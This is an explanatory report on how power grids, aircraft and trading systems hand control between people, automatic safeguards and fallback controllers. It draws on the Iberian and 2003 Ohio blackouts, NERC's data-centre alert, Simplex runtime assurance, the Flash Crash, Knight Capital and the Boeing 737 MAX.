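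The European scale for classifying incidents is also designed for slower events, because it counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. In a passage reproduced by the blog gruizlegal (2026), the panel explains that Spain's voltage stayed above 110% of nominal for 16 seconds. The overvoltage that helped black out two countries therefore did not qualify as a violation.

### Ohio, 2003: an hour without alarms

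The blackout of 14 August 2003 also affected about 50 million people, in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, but the operators had much longer to prevent it. In its 2004 final report, the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the blackout began in northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid.

At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working without any sign that it had failed. Operators received no new alarms, as they would on a quiet afternoon. The company's computer staff later noticed the crashed servers and restarted them. This didn't bring the alarms back, and the staff didn't check with the operators whether it had.

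At 3:05 a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and tripped while carrying less than half its rated load. A second line touched a tree at 3:32 and a third at 3:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 4:05:57 a relay responded to heavy load and low voltage on a fourth line as if they were a short circuit and disconnected it. After that the failures spread too fast for anyone to stop them, and by about 4:13 most of the damage was done.

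An hour passed between the first and last of those line trips. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 would have averted the blackout. The operators had the authority to order this and 24 minutes to do it after the third line failed. They might have been reluctant to cut off so many customers while the power was still on, but they never considered it because they didn't know how weak the grid had become.

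FirstEnergy's operators got hints by telephone. At 2:32 a neighbouring company called about a line that had tripped and reconnected itself, but the operators had received no alarm for it. A missing alarm can mean that nothing happened or that the alarm system is broken. No operator told the computer staff that something was seriously wrong with the alarm system until about 3:42.

The regional coordinator was supposed to monitor several companies' grids. An analyst there had switched off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid, in order to correct an error, and then forgot to switch them back on. This failure to return control to the automation removed a second source of information that same afternoon.

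FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms, which is easier to miss than receiving far too many to read, as operators at the Milford Haven refinery had. If the alarm system had sent a regular test signal, and separate equipment had warned the operators when the signal stopped, they would have learned of the fault within minutes.

### Data centres that disconnect in seconds

North American grids now face a problem that develops about as fast as the Spanish failure did. On 10 July 2024, a piece of equipment on a 230 kV line in Virginia failed. Automatic switches tried to restore the line several times, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Protection relays cleared each one properly, but the voltage dipped every time.

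Nearby data centres had backup power supplies that counted the dips. After three within a minute, many of them switched the computers to backup power and kept them there until someone reconnected them by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, slightly more than the largest loss of supply that the Nordic grid companies hold reserves for. Because the loss was in demand, frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to disconnect voltage-supporting equipment to lower the voltage. The grid kept running, and the only customers who lost grid power were those who had chosen these settings.

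The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the continent's grids, reviewed that event and others like it. NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) papers refer to many such losses since 2022 in the eastern and Texas grids, none of which existing planning studies had predicted. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, adds that NERC has observed large oscillations, and that these events happen within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

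NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), issued on 4 May, is a Level 3 alert, the most serious of its three kinds and only the third NERC has ever issued. It covers what NERC calls computational loads, which include AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres, and it sets out seven actions for grid companies and planners:

1. Collect detailed data on each site, including the voltages and delays at which it disconnects and reconnects.
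2. Study how much more of this load an area can take, and what would happen if many sites dropped out together.
3. Repeat the studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
4. Test sites as they are connected, if possible with the voltage 10% above and 10% below normal.
5. Make sure that ordinary faults, correctly cleared, don't cut these sites off from the grid.
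6. Install recorders that capture how sites behave during disturbances.
7. Set up direct communication between control rooms and sites, so that operators can give instructions.

Most of this work happens before an event. The recorders help engineers afterwards, and would fill the kind of gap in the evidence that hampered the Spanish investigation. Only the seventh action gives an operator something to do during an event. Data centres drop out in a fraction of a second, too fast for a phone call to prevent, but a call could keep 1,500 MW from coming back all at once.

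The alert is weakest on the kind of load loss that happened in Virginia, where the customers' own equipment reduced the load. Its fifth action excludes such cases. For these, NERC asks grid companies to work with data centres on staying connected through voltage dips "where possible". This is partly because data centres aren't yet on NERC's register of companies that must follow its standards, though NERC is working on adding them.

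The alert also does not compel companies to carry out the seven actions. It required them only to acknowledge it and report their progress by 3 August, although ReliabilityFirst's letter says companies must implement the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) sets December 2026 as the target for its board to adopt a binding standard.

### What more time would have changed

One way to separate these failures is to ask what the operators could have done with another ten minutes. In Spain, with ten minutes from 12:32:00, they could probably have connected many more reactors. In Virginia, ten minutes' notice of the voltage dips would have let somebody ask the data centres to change their settings. Neither event left enough time for a person to act, even one trained to respond faster.

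In Ohio, another ten minutes would have changed very little. Lines had already been tripping for most of an hour without alarms, and the operators needed someone to tell them that this was happening. Spain's operators also lacked information in the quiet ten minutes before the voltage rose. They couldn't see the voltages at the plants' relays, the output of small solar installations or the shortfall in reactive power. Switching the reactors automatically would have addressed the lack of time, but the operators would still have lacked this information, which they might need for another grid problem.

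More time would not have made the Iberian load shedding work, because it responded to frequency when the danger was voltage. The data centres' power supplies had a similar mismatch. Their owners had set them to protect computers from a bad electricity supply, which they did, but nobody had considered the grid's stability when choosing the settings. In both cases the equipment acted quickly and followed its settings, so the mistake was in what engineers had chosen, years earlier, for it to measure and protect.

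## Limits and fallback controllers decided in advance

Advance authorisation is the only form of handoff fast enough for events like those in Spain and Virginia. It can be as simple as one number set in a relay or as complex as a second controller that takes over when the first has problems.

### Who sets the limits

The table compares four common examples.

| Example | Who decides, and when | What happens without a person | How people review it |
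|---|---|---|---|
| Relay settings | Protection engineers, before a new or altered line goes into service | The relay trips a breaker, often within 0.1 s | North American companies must, at least every six years, either restudy how their relays work together or check that fault currents have changed by less than 15% |
| Automatic load shedding | Grid planners, who choose the frequencies and the share of customers | Relays disconnect customers in steps | North American planners must reassess the design at least every five years |
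| Remedial action schemes | Engineers design the scheme, a regional coordinator approves it, and operators may arm it hour by hour | The scheme cuts generation or demand, sometimes within 0.1 s | Planners evaluate it at least every five years, and its owner helps to analyse each operation |
| Safety shutdown systems | A plant's engineers, after a study of its hazards | The system closes valves or stops equipment | Engineers test it regularly, and US plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals must revisit the hazard study every five years |

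Operators have nothing to decide during the event with relays and load shedding, and a safety shutdown system is similar. If the pressure in a vessel passes a set value, the system closes the fuel valve. Under the international standard IEC 61511, engineers also decide how reliable each such function has to be. At the second of four levels, it must work at least 99% of the times it is needed. Operators can often bypass a function temporarily to test a sensor or start up the plant, so somebody also has to decide who may do this and for how long.

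Remedial action schemes leave more to the operator. Like the Nordic system protection schemes, they respond to specified conditions with actions that engineers chose beforehand. *Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) to Quickly and Affordably Connect New Generation* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer using 1,000 MW, supplied by two 500 MW lines. If one line fails, the other is badly overloaded. The conventional solution is to build a third line. A remedial action scheme would instead cut the customer's demand by 500 MW as soon as a line failed.

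These schemes can be almost as fast as relays. According to *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS*, the scheme at the Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming has five cycles of the 60 Hz current, or 83 milliseconds, to disconnect a generator for the most severe faults, including the time the breaker takes to open.

But a scheme acts only if someone or something has armed it. BPA's *Grid Mod* (2020) describes how operators did this by hand on most of the federal transmission grid in the north-western United States. Every hour, they chose which generators the scheme would disconnect if a particular line failed, so they decided in advance what it might do in a fraction of a second. They armed generators in large blocks, with cautious margins. They risked leaving a line overloaded if they armed too little generation, or disconnecting generation that the grid needed if they armed too much.

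BPA has been automating this step too, partly because wind and solar output changes quickly and the region's electricity market works in five-minute periods. Engineers now write rules that select the generators based on current power flows and planned outages, which BPA expects will reduce arming errors. Because people now decide on the rules instead of selecting generators every hour, a mistake stays in use until someone notices it, rather than for the usual hour.

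Review therefore becomes more important. *PRC-012-2*, a NERC standard that the US energy regulator approved in 2017, sets out a fairly thorough review process for remedial action schemes. The owner must submit a new or altered scheme to the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the grid across a wide area. The coordinator has four months to review it, and the owner must resolve any reliability problems before putting the scheme into service. A 2015 draft of the standard justifies this choice of reviewer on the grounds that planners and owners may have business relationships that create a conflict of interest.

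Every five years, planners must check that the scheme still solves the original problem and does not interfere with other schemes. For most schemes, they must also check that the grid would stay stable if a single faulty component triggered the scheme by mistake. When a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner has 120 days to help establish whether the conditions justified it, whether it worked as designed and whether it did harm. If the analysis finds a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a plan to correct it. The owner must test most schemes every six years.

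A scheme reviewed in this way would meet Baum and Laux's standard for oversight, but a grid that is gaining data centres could change a lot in five years.

### A second controller in reserve

A fixed threshold is enough for a device that does one thing. A learned controller, such as a neural network trained on data or simulations, is harder to confine because engineers can't check what it would do in every possible state. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) proposes letting the complicated controller run the system only while a simple one could still return it to a safe state.

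Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that may contain errors and a slow one that is proven correct. You can run the fast program, check that its output is in order, and use the slow program if the output is wrong or late. The result is correct however bad the fast program is.

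A physical system rarely allows such a check, because nobody can prove that a command to a generator is the right one. But a monitor may be able to tell whether the command would leave the system in a state from which the fallback controller could recover. In Sha's Simplex design, which is based on this idea, the monitor tests each command from the main controller, accepts it if recovery would still be possible afterwards, and otherwise hands control to the fallback.

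The Boeing 777 applies a similar idea. Its normal controller runs new and complex software, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older control laws can handle.

Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for designs that check a controller while it works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain why a monitor can't just look for violations of the safety limit. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor has to keep the car within the smaller set of states from which the brakes can still stop it:

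speed ≤ √(2 × braking deceleration × distance to the wall)

With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and 25 metres in which to stop, the highest recoverable speed is 20 metres per second. A better fallback, such as stronger brakes, would let the main controller drive faster. A very cautious fallback would force it to drive slower and make the monitor intervene often.

Engineers can work out the recoverable states beforehand or have the monitor calculate them as it runs. Working them out beforehand takes less computing during operation but becomes impractical for complicated systems. A monitor that calculates them as it runs repeatedly simulates what would happen if the fallback took over now. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a more cautious form, real-time reachability, which analyses the plant's possible future behaviour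 within the available computing time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to tailor the switching rule to each system with either method.

This has worked in military aviation with a human as the main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted three times over the radio to recover. At about the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the student's aircraft rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the student survived.

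The Air Force had authorised this kind of takeover beforehand, and much of the design concerned when the system should not intervene. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to getting the system accepted. In a study of when pilots would pull up, researchers found that a recovery starting within the last 1.5 seconds would not bother pilots. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A wider margin would have been safer in theory, but might have left the aircraft with no protection.

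### How wide the margin has to be

The smallest safe margin depends on how fast the system can approach its limit and how long the fallback needs to stop it:

margin ≥ fastest rate of change × (monitoring delay + recovery delay)

Suppose the voltage on a grid must not exceed 420 kV and can rise by at most 2 kV per second. The monitor takes 0.2 seconds to detect that the voltage has crossed a threshold and switch controllers, and the fallback takes another 0.3 seconds to stop the rise. The voltage can rise by 1 kV in those 0.5 seconds, so the threshold has to be set at 419 kV.

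If the fallback is an operator who needs 60 seconds, the margin is 120 kV, so the operator would have to take over at 300 kV. That threshold is unusable on a 400 kV grid because the voltage is always above 300 kV and the operator would never hand control back.

The table gives the takeover voltage for other delays, and for a slower rise of 3 kV per minute.

| Total delay | Rise of 2 kV per second | Rise of 3 kV per minute |
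|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 419 kV | 419.98 kV |
| 10 s | 400 kV | 419.5 kV |
| 60 s | 300 kV | 417 kV |

With the slower rise, the operator is a good fallback. A company could sensibly use both the operator and an automatic controller, with an alarm to the operator at 417 kV and the controller acting at 419 kV if the operator hasn't solved the problem.

The formula has to use the fastest rate that could occur during the delay, which may be much higher than the rate when the monitor first reacts. In Spain, each group of plants that disconnected made the voltage rise further. If a similar cascade could push the rise to 6 kV per second, the margin for a half-second delay would have to be 3 kV plus any measurement error. The fallback also needs enough equipment that absorbs reactive power to stop the rise, because a larger margin can't make up for a shortage of it.

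The rules for the Nordic fast frequency reserve contain the same trade-off between delay and margin, because slower providers have to start at a higher frequency. If the frequency fell by a third of a hertz per second, providers using any of the three permitted settings would reach full power at about 49.27 Hz.

### Correcting an action instead of switching

Handing over to a fallback controller can be a drastic response when the main controller's command is only slightly too strong. An action filter makes a smaller correction. It is often proposed for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Before each action takes effect, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

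choose the action closest to the proposed one, provided that the system stays recoverable

For example, a learned controller might propose that a battery inject 40 Mvar of reactive power, which would raise the voltage nearby. If the voltage stays recoverable only up to 15 Mvar, the filter reduces the command to 15. The monitor's test is the same as in Simplex, but the system keeps as much of the proposal as is safe. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a fallback controller, in case the filter finds no acceptable action.

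Designers can also train the learned controller to be more careful by taking points off its score for risky behaviour. This may make dangerous actions rarer but, unlike a filter, a penalty doesn't block them.

Researchers disagree about which method runs more smoothly. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Simplex can switch rapidly back and forth between controllers, or chatter, which wears out the equipment, and filters avoid this. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, associate chattering with filters instead. Which method is smoother probably depends on how engineers build each one. A simple remedy for Simplex is to keep the fallback controller running until a separate condition is met, which may be that an operator has assessed the problem and returned control. That adds a handoff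 when there is usually time for one.

Jäger and colleagues think the main weakness of Simplex is that the fallback is certified to recover from only a limited set of states. If that set is small, the main controller has little freedom. Their design for mobile robots switches between several fallback controllers, and it kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Neural Simplex lets the fallback pass some information to the main controller, which reduces unnecessary switching.

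All these designs need a safe state to fall back to. A car can stop and an aircraft can circle, but a grid has to keep running. Its last resort is load shedding, which cuts off customers. An unnecessary fallback may therefore do damage on a grid, so a cautious monitor, which triggers the fallback more readily, does more harm there than on a robot.

### GridPilot: a fast path around a slow controller

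*GridPilot* (Constantinescu and Atienza, 2026) describes a controller that lets an AI data centre reduce its power when the grid's frequency falls, and is meant to meet the Nordic response requirement of 0.7 seconds. The fastest of its three layers adjusts the power of each GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, 200 times a second. The next predicts each computer's workload once a second, and the slowest chooses an overall power level every hour.

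When the grid needs help quickly, the command doesn't wait for the two predictive layers. A small separate program, which the paper calls a safety island, sends it directly to the chips. The paper traces the response for a 10 MW data centre that has promised to cut 2 MW:

| Time after the trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | A message from the grid company arrives |
| 1 ms | The safety island reads it and looks up the new power level in a table |
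| 6 ms | It has sent a new power cap to every GPU |
| 97 ms | The GPUs have all but reached the new level |
| About 1 s | The middle layer rebalances power among the GPUs |
| Within the hour | The slowest layer chooses a new overall power level |

The safety island has fewer than 400 lines of code and runs on a dedicated processor core. It looks up its response in a table prepared in advance, so it doesn't need to make predictions. Constantinescu and Atienza formally prove that it finishes within 20 milliseconds, provided that the operating system gives it the promised priority. People's role is to decide beforehand how much power the data centre will offer.

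The timing figures come from a much smaller system. Constantinescu and Atienza used three Nvidia V100 GPUs in one machine, which together draw at most 900 watts, less than a ten-thousandth of what the data centre in the example draws. They ran 30 trials with each of three workloads. The median response time was about 97 milliseconds for each workload, and the slowest response took 101 milliseconds, well within the requirement.

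A real installation could respond more slowly or less accurately than the test system did. The tests used an artificial network message as the trigger, whereas providers of the Nordic reserve have to measure the frequency themselves, which takes additional time. The researchers also timed the response at the GPUs, although grid companies pay for changes at the site's electricity meter. Cooling equipment doesn't slow down in proportion to the chips, and the paper estimates that ignoring this would make the response at the meter fall short by 4 to 7 percentage points. The researchers tested their proposed correction only in simulations. The tests also didn't include newer GPUs, which have larger power swings.

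The evidence that the bypass is necessary is weaker than the paper suggests. Without it, the slowest 1% of responses took more than 250 milliseconds, which the researchers say would fail a grid company's test. But 250 milliseconds is well within the 700-millisecond deadline, and the paper doesn't show that any response missed it. Predictability is the better argument for the bypass, because the ordinary software sometimes paused to clear its memory, and such pauses could be longer on a busy system with thousands of chips.

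### Learned controllers for grid emergencies

GridPilot's fast path doesn't learn anything. Other researchers want a learned controller to make the emergency decision itself, such as which customers to disconnect when voltage stays low after a fault. Most grid companies use fixed rules for this kind of disconnection, known as under-voltage load shedding. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is one of many attempts to replace those rules with a controller that adapts to the situation.

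The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has worked on this for years. Its *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a two-level design, with local controllers for different areas of the grid and a higher level that coordinates them. A single central controller would need measurements from across the grid and would have to send commands back. Separate local controllers avoid this, but without coordination they disconnect more customers than necessary in some places and may not restore the voltage in others.

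More recent tests cover different parts of an emergency:

- *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with a control method based on mathematical stability theory, using a simulated grid with nine connection points. The wide-area controllers improved stability after sudden changes in demand. They worked on top of the conventional controls and did not replace them.
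- *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) trained a controller to restore power to critical customers after an outage and tested it in 15 scenarios. In one of them, a conventional planning method used up its stored energy early and later had to disconnect customers again. The learned controller restored power more cautiously.
- *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) looked at what happens when a controller has unreliable information about demand. With corrected data, even a simple rule kept the simulated grid running substantially longer. The study also tested a learned controller under greater uncertainty than it had met in training.

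The third study is a reason for caution about the other two. If better data can make a simple rule work much better, a learned controller has to be compared with a simple rule that has equally good data. Otherwise the controller may get credit for gains that came from better measurements.

None of these papers reports a learned controller handling emergencies on a live grid. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues wrote in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (PNNL, 2021) that AI could not replace existing real-time applications but could help operators make decisions. Their examples of AI in use were mostly forecasts and equipment monitoring, and they listed PNNL's own emergency controller as continuing research. AI has improved greatly since then, so their view of what it can do is out of date. A grid company may also have started a trial without publishing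 it.

Some of the obstacles they listed come more from the data and the grid than from the AI's abilities. Serious emergencies are rare, so there is little real data for testing a controller, and companies often don't share what they have. The layout of the grid also changes constantly. A Simplex design could help, because engineers would have to verify the monitor and the fallback but not the whole learned controller. The existing load-shedding relays might serve as the fallback if the monitor acted early enough for them to work.

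### Outdated limits

One objection to advance authorisation is that the grid can change after engineers set the limits. PacifiCorp had to update its remedial action scheme at Jim Bridger because of new wind farms in eastern Wyoming (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2021, *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation*).

Engineers can review the limits when a large wind farm applies for a connection, as it has to, but rooftop solar panels and new settings in a data centre's power supplies may not need an application. A review every five years will catch these changes eventually, but a company shouldn't wait that long if it sees that demand or generation in an area has changed a lot.

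A limit can also be wrong from the start. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that engineers often calculate limits with one model of the grid, while the control room's software uses another. Investigators of a large 2011 blackout in Arizona and Southern California found that differences between the models could produce conflicting results.

One reply is to recalculate limits continually, as BPA's automatic arming does. Jäger and colleagues do something similar for robots, using software to work out which states are recoverable under current conditions. This keeps the limits current but adds software that could fail, and Hobbs and colleagues raise the question of "who checks the checker?" Supporters of Simplex answer that the switching logic should be simple enough to verify, which is harder when the limits keep changing. A reasonable compromise would be to let software tighten a limit by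 itself where an overly tight limit does little harm, but require an engineer's approval to loosen it.

### Threats that nobody planned for

Remedial action schemes respond only to conditions that engineers have specified, and engineers can leave out even a failure they know about. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a European case in which a switch opened and split a substation into two parts. Power took new routes, several lines overloaded, and the resulting failures divided the grid in two within 20 seconds. This type of failure was known, but the studies omitted it because their grid model did not include such switches.

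Limits on the state of the system handle surprises better than lists of events do. The F-16's collision avoidance system works regardless of why the aircraft is diving, so it protects both an unconscious pilot and one who is looking the wrong way. Automatic load shedding likewise responds to low frequency whatever the cause. But it can still miss a danger it doesn't measure, as in the Iberian blackout, where the problem was high voltage.

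Even a monitor that measures the right things relies on a model to predict whether the fallback can recover. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system departs significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for disturbances up to a certain size, but they have to choose that size in advance too. An operator may be able to improvise if an unforeseen problem develops over several minutes, but if it develops in seconds, the grid has to rely on whatever spare capacity it has.

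### Devices that interfere with one another

Protective devices that each work correctly can still make matters worse together, as PNNL found with uncoordinated load shedding. The number of possible interactions grows quickly, from 45 pairs among ten remedial action schemes to 780 among 40, not counting combinations of three or more.

NERC's standard requires planners to look for such conflicts. Levitt and colleagues recommend keeping schemes simple and giving them separate areas of influence, so that most pairs can't affect each other. Some grid companies also limit the damage that one scheme can do. The company that runs the grid in the central United States generally lets a scheme that permanently replaces a grid upgrade disconnect at most 200 MW of demand and 600 MW of generation.

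Another solution is to combine the devices. Aircraft designers have merged the system that avoids the ground with the one that avoids other aircraft, so that a pilot escaping a mid-air collision doesn't fly into a hill. Hobbs and colleagues say the combined system chooses better manoeuvres but costs much more and takes longer to develop. Separate systems are easier to verify, but someone has to decide which one takes priority when they disagree.

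Grid companies disagree about whether the complexity is worthwhile. California has used remedial action schemes to connect 21,000 MW of renewable generation, according to Levitt and colleagues, who favour the schemes. Texas allows them only as a temporary measure. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, had relied on one near a New Jersey nuclear site since 1987. In 2015 it recommended spending $275 million on grid upgrades, including a new power line under the Delaware River, so that it would no longer need the scheme.

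## Stopping automation that is going wrong

A controller can go wrong while staying inside its limits, and the limits themselves can be wrong. Suppose the controller that relieves overloaded lines starts cutting the output of the wrong power stations. A monitor could suspend its commands automatically, or an operator could either switch it off or leave it running and reverse each bad command by hand. If the controller has stopped, somebody has to decide when to restart it.

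| Intervention | Who or what acts | What it needs | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | A monitor, on a condition that people chose beforehand | A state in which the system can wait | It covers only part of the system |
| Human stop | An operator | The same, and an operator willing to act before knowing the cause | The operator looks for the cause first |
| Human correction | An operator, while the automation keeps running | Corrections that keep up with the automation | The automation repeats its error |
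| Restart | An operator or engineer, later | A repaired fault, and a system that can take the load again | The fault returns, or the backlog overwhelms the system |

A stock exchange can pause trading for five minutes, though someone who urgently needs to sell may lose money, but a power grid can't go that long without control. If all the controllers froze on the grid in the earlier example, with 30 GW of machines and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and demand then rose by just 0.3 GW, the frequency would fall below 49 Hz after roughly 16 seconds.

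On a power grid or an aircraft in flight, people can stop one controller but not the whole process, so someone or something else must take over that controller's job immediately. Even a circling aircraft needs a pilot or an automated system to fly it. Correcting the automation while it runs avoids the need for a replacement, so it is tempting even when switching the automation off would be better.

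### Five seconds without trading

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The US regulators for shares (the SEC) and futures (the CFTC) investigated it together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account at length.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The fund used an algorithm with a simple target:

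contracts to sell per minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

The algorithm did not factor in price. It sold faster when trading volume rose, even if other people's panic was causing the rise.

Some firms normally buy contracts from sellers and resell them to longer-term buyers within the day. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms together never held more than 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund was selling. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price had just dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second.

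The exchange's computers then halted E-mini trading for five seconds. A falling price can trigger customers' standing orders to sell, and those sales can push the price down to the next customer's trigger. The exchange's safeguard halts trading when such a chain reaction would move the E-mini by more than 6 points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange reopened with the auction it uses every morning to find a starting price, and the E-mini then rose by more than 40 points.

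CME Group (2010) says the pause led to the recovery by letting buyers return. The exchange has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can test what would have happened without the pause. But the explanation fits the sequence of events well, since the market was short of buy orders at that moment and five seconds is a long time for trading software. People probably contributed little during the pause, since they had already chosen the 6-point range and how long the pause would last. The safeguard also worked without anyone needing to know who was selling or why.

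The pause covered only the E-mini. Individual shares kept trading, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. In June the SEC approved a rule for halting trading in individual shares across all US exchanges. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the rule stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. US exchanges have since replaced it with price bands.

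A pause that lets software refill a list of orders can be much shorter than one in which people have to work out what the news means. An advisory committee to the two regulators concluded that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Five minutes gives a person time to read the news and think about it.

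### Forty-five minutes of looking for the cause

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, could have safely stopped its faulty software at any time on 1 August 2012. Instead, its staff tried to repair the software while it was trading, and the company lost more than $460 million. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

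The software was a router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight had updated it for a new trading programme, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The old function originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares, and never tested the function again.

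When trading opened at 9:30 a.m., the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back.

Senior staff saw a large position building up from the start, but it was in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen gave no alerts, didn't show the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too, although undoing the latest change is often a good guess.

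A router that stops sending orders does little further harm. Customers have to wait or go elsewhere, and the firm still holds whatever it has already bought, but the position stops growing. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. Suppose disconnecting the router for ten minutes would have cost $1 million in lost business (an invented figure). Disconnecting would have been worthwhile if there was more than a 1% chance that the router was causing losses at that rate. Staff who saw the large unexplained position could have made this decision without knowing anything about the eighth server. The SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

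An automatic stop would have been quicker still. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to anything that could block orders. Unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million per second on average, so a linked limit would have stopped the router almost immediately. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped it in under a minute and a half. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

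Staff also received a warning almost an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent them 97 emails that named the old function and the router. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in, so nobody noticed the problem before the market opened.

Knight paid $12 million in the settlement, the first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their direct access to markets (SEC (2013)). Brokers are now legally required to have limits that block orders automatically, so they can't rely only on somebody watching a screen.

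### Correcting an aircraft again and again

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to deal with faulty automation without being able to pause the flight. Two of these aircraft crashed: Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 157.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that lowered the aircraft's nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing had added it to improve handling when the wings met the air at a steep angle. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, a high reading from either of the two sensors measuring this angle was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser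 again.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high compared with the right one. Over the last six minutes or so, the automation pushed the nose down more than 20 times, about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered each push, though not fully towards the end. The effect of repeated correction is easy to calculate:

remaining nose-down movement after n rounds = n × (automatic movement − pilot's correction)

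If a pilot corrects 90% of each nose-down push by the automation, the uncorrected movement after ten pushes adds up to one full push. Unlike the automation, the pilot can tire, and must keep making accurate corrections while trying to find out what is wrong.

The previous crew of the same aircraft had faced the same problem and survived. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, he told an engineer about warnings for airspeed, altitude and control forces. The aircraft then took off again with the sensor still faulty.

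On the Ethiopian flight, the data suggest that the crew also used the cutout switches, which stopped the automation but left the aircraft difficult to fly. The stabiliser was still too far nose-down, and the switches had disconnected the electric control that the pilots would normally use to move it back, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two short electric corrections, which indicate that the motor was on again. Five seconds later, the automation moved the stabiliser nose-down once more and the aircraft pitched towards the ground.

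Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise such a fault and take "immediate action" to correct it. The NTSB does not specify how many seconds "immediate" means. The Ethiopian captain was quick to counter the first automatic movement, starting about three seconds after it ended, but the pilots took longer to recognise the repeated movements as a single fault that called for the cutout switches.

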